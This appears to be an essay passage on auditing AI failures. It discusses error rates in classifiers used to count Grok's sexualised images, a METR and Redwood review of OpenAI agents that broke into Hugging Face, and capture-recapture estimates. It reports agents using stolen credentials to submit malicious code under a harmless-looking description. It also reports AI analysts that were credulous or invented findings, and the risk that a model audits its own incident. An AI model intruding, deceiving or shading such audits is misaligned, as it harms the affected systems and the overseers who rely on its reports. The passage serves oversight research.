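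The classifiers' error rates are harder to determine. The Times checked a selection of posts by hand, but Conger and colleagues don't say how many, or how often the models were wrong. Bouchaud reports that a manual examination of 100 images confirmed the model's fractions. An estimate from 100 images can easily be off by 10 percentage points, and the fractions may match even if some labels are wrong, because errors can cancel out. MLex describes CCDH's classification as AI-assisted, while a CCDH spokesperson quoted in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images* called the sample "manually reviewed". Both could be true if people checked the model's labels.

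Sexualised images were so common that moderate classifier errors would hardly change the main estimate. If CCDH's classifier caught every sexualised image but wrongly flagged a tenth of the others, the true share would be 61 per cent instead of 65, or about 2.8 million images.

The estimate for children is much more fragile. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children and scaled that count up to an estimate of 23,338. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. If the classifier had wrongly added 1 in 400 of the other images to this group, about half of the 101 would be false alarms. People can easily check 101 images, but checking them won't find children whom the model mistook for adults.

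The Gemini model judged that about 2 per cent of the images, roughly 400, showed someone aged 18 or under. Bouchaud checked these by hand and identified 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire, some of them very young. Reading the conversations also showed that teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with harmless requests, and other users had replied with sexual ones. A classifier looking at single images couldn't find this pattern. Bouchaud also found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda, which none of the five questions covered, so a person probably noticed it while looking through the material.

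X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 January, and a week later said it would stop people from prompting Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues report that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. A test that only repeated the old bikini requests would have missed those images. The restrictions did not cover Grok's app and website, where users generate images in private and outsiders can't draw a random sample.

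### Reviewing the Hugging Face logs

People can seldom read all the relevant records, even when they have them. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they did it.

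The researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to work with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. Even if each transcript were only a million tokens long, one person reading full-time would need about 30 years to read all the transcripts.

OpenAI initially gave the researchers about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that took part without leaving any of the expected signs. After the researchers noted that their data were incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from agents that a broader search had linked to the shared message board. The researchers already had some of these transcripts.

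To check this selection, the researchers drew a random sample of 100 messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 per cent of the board's relevant activity. If they traced all 100, the rule of three would support a figure of at least 97 per cent. The check took little reading, but it couldn't cover messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, which the researchers believe were a small minority.

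Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading, searching the transcripts and picking out passages for people to inspect. This used roughly $400,000 in API credits and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was itself hard to check. Wijk and colleagues say a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time they had.

The analysis agents made mistakes that the researchers didn't catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But the team also misread the material, at first taking a recurring name in the messages for a stage of a project and learning only on their third visit that the name belonged to an agent.

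GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not clearly describe this as malicious and deceptive. The team asked another analysis agent to review the case, and it replied that the first analysis might have overstated the concern. Asking the same model twice is a poor check on this kind of bias. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

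A more serious worry is that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models involved in the incident. The team did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have detected a lie. A judge from another company would reduce this risk but might have its own biases.

The team spot-checked the AI's work as far as it could and adjusted the prompts, with somewhat better results. But spot checks can't show what the AI missed. To find that, people would also have to read random stretches of transcript, which would be slow because the team found that short passages made little sense without a lot of context. OpenAI has said that it slowed some research and strengthened its security and monitoring, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

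### What case reports can't tell us

A single well-documented case proves that a method can miss a certain kind of failure, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Measuring that would require collecting all the failures of that kind, including those the method caught, and calculating the share it missed. But when a routine test catches a fault before release, the company usually fixes it, and outsiders may never hear about it.

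Case reports also make the testing methods that companies use most look worse than they are. Any failure that surfaces after release got past the pre-release tests. If most of those tests are automated, most public failures will be ones that automated tests missed, even if human testers would have missed them too. It is also easier to find a method that would have worked once the failure is known, as OpenAI did with calculator hacking.

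People are more likely to report visible failures. Millions of people could see Grok's images, and ChatGPT's flattery reached a huge number of users within days. If the shop's assistant wrongly refused refunds to a few customers in private chats, probably nobody would write about it.

Companies also have a lot of control over what outsiders learn. OpenAI disclosed only in its second account of the sycophantic update that some experts had doubts before the launch. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the METR report. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected their drafting and editing. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of the US Congress quoted in the Indian Express, believed the Hugging Face incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure because companies report such incidents voluntarily.

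METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and has documented 44 in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Better logs would make the record less selective. Companies would also have to publish how many times their agents ran without an incident before anyone could calculate failure rates.

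A builder can roughly estimate how many failures nobody caught by running two methods separately and comparing the results. Suppose people find 20 distinct vulnerabilities in the refund assistant, an automated tester finds 30, and 10 appear in both sets. The automated tester found half of the vulnerabilities that people found. If it also found half of all those that exist, there are 60 in total. The two methods found 40 between them, which leaves 20 that both missed. Ecologists use this calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

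The calculation assumes that the two methods' chances of finding a given vulnerability are unrelated. But both will probably find the obvious ones, so the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any vulnerability that neither method could find, such as one that appears only in a language neither tests.
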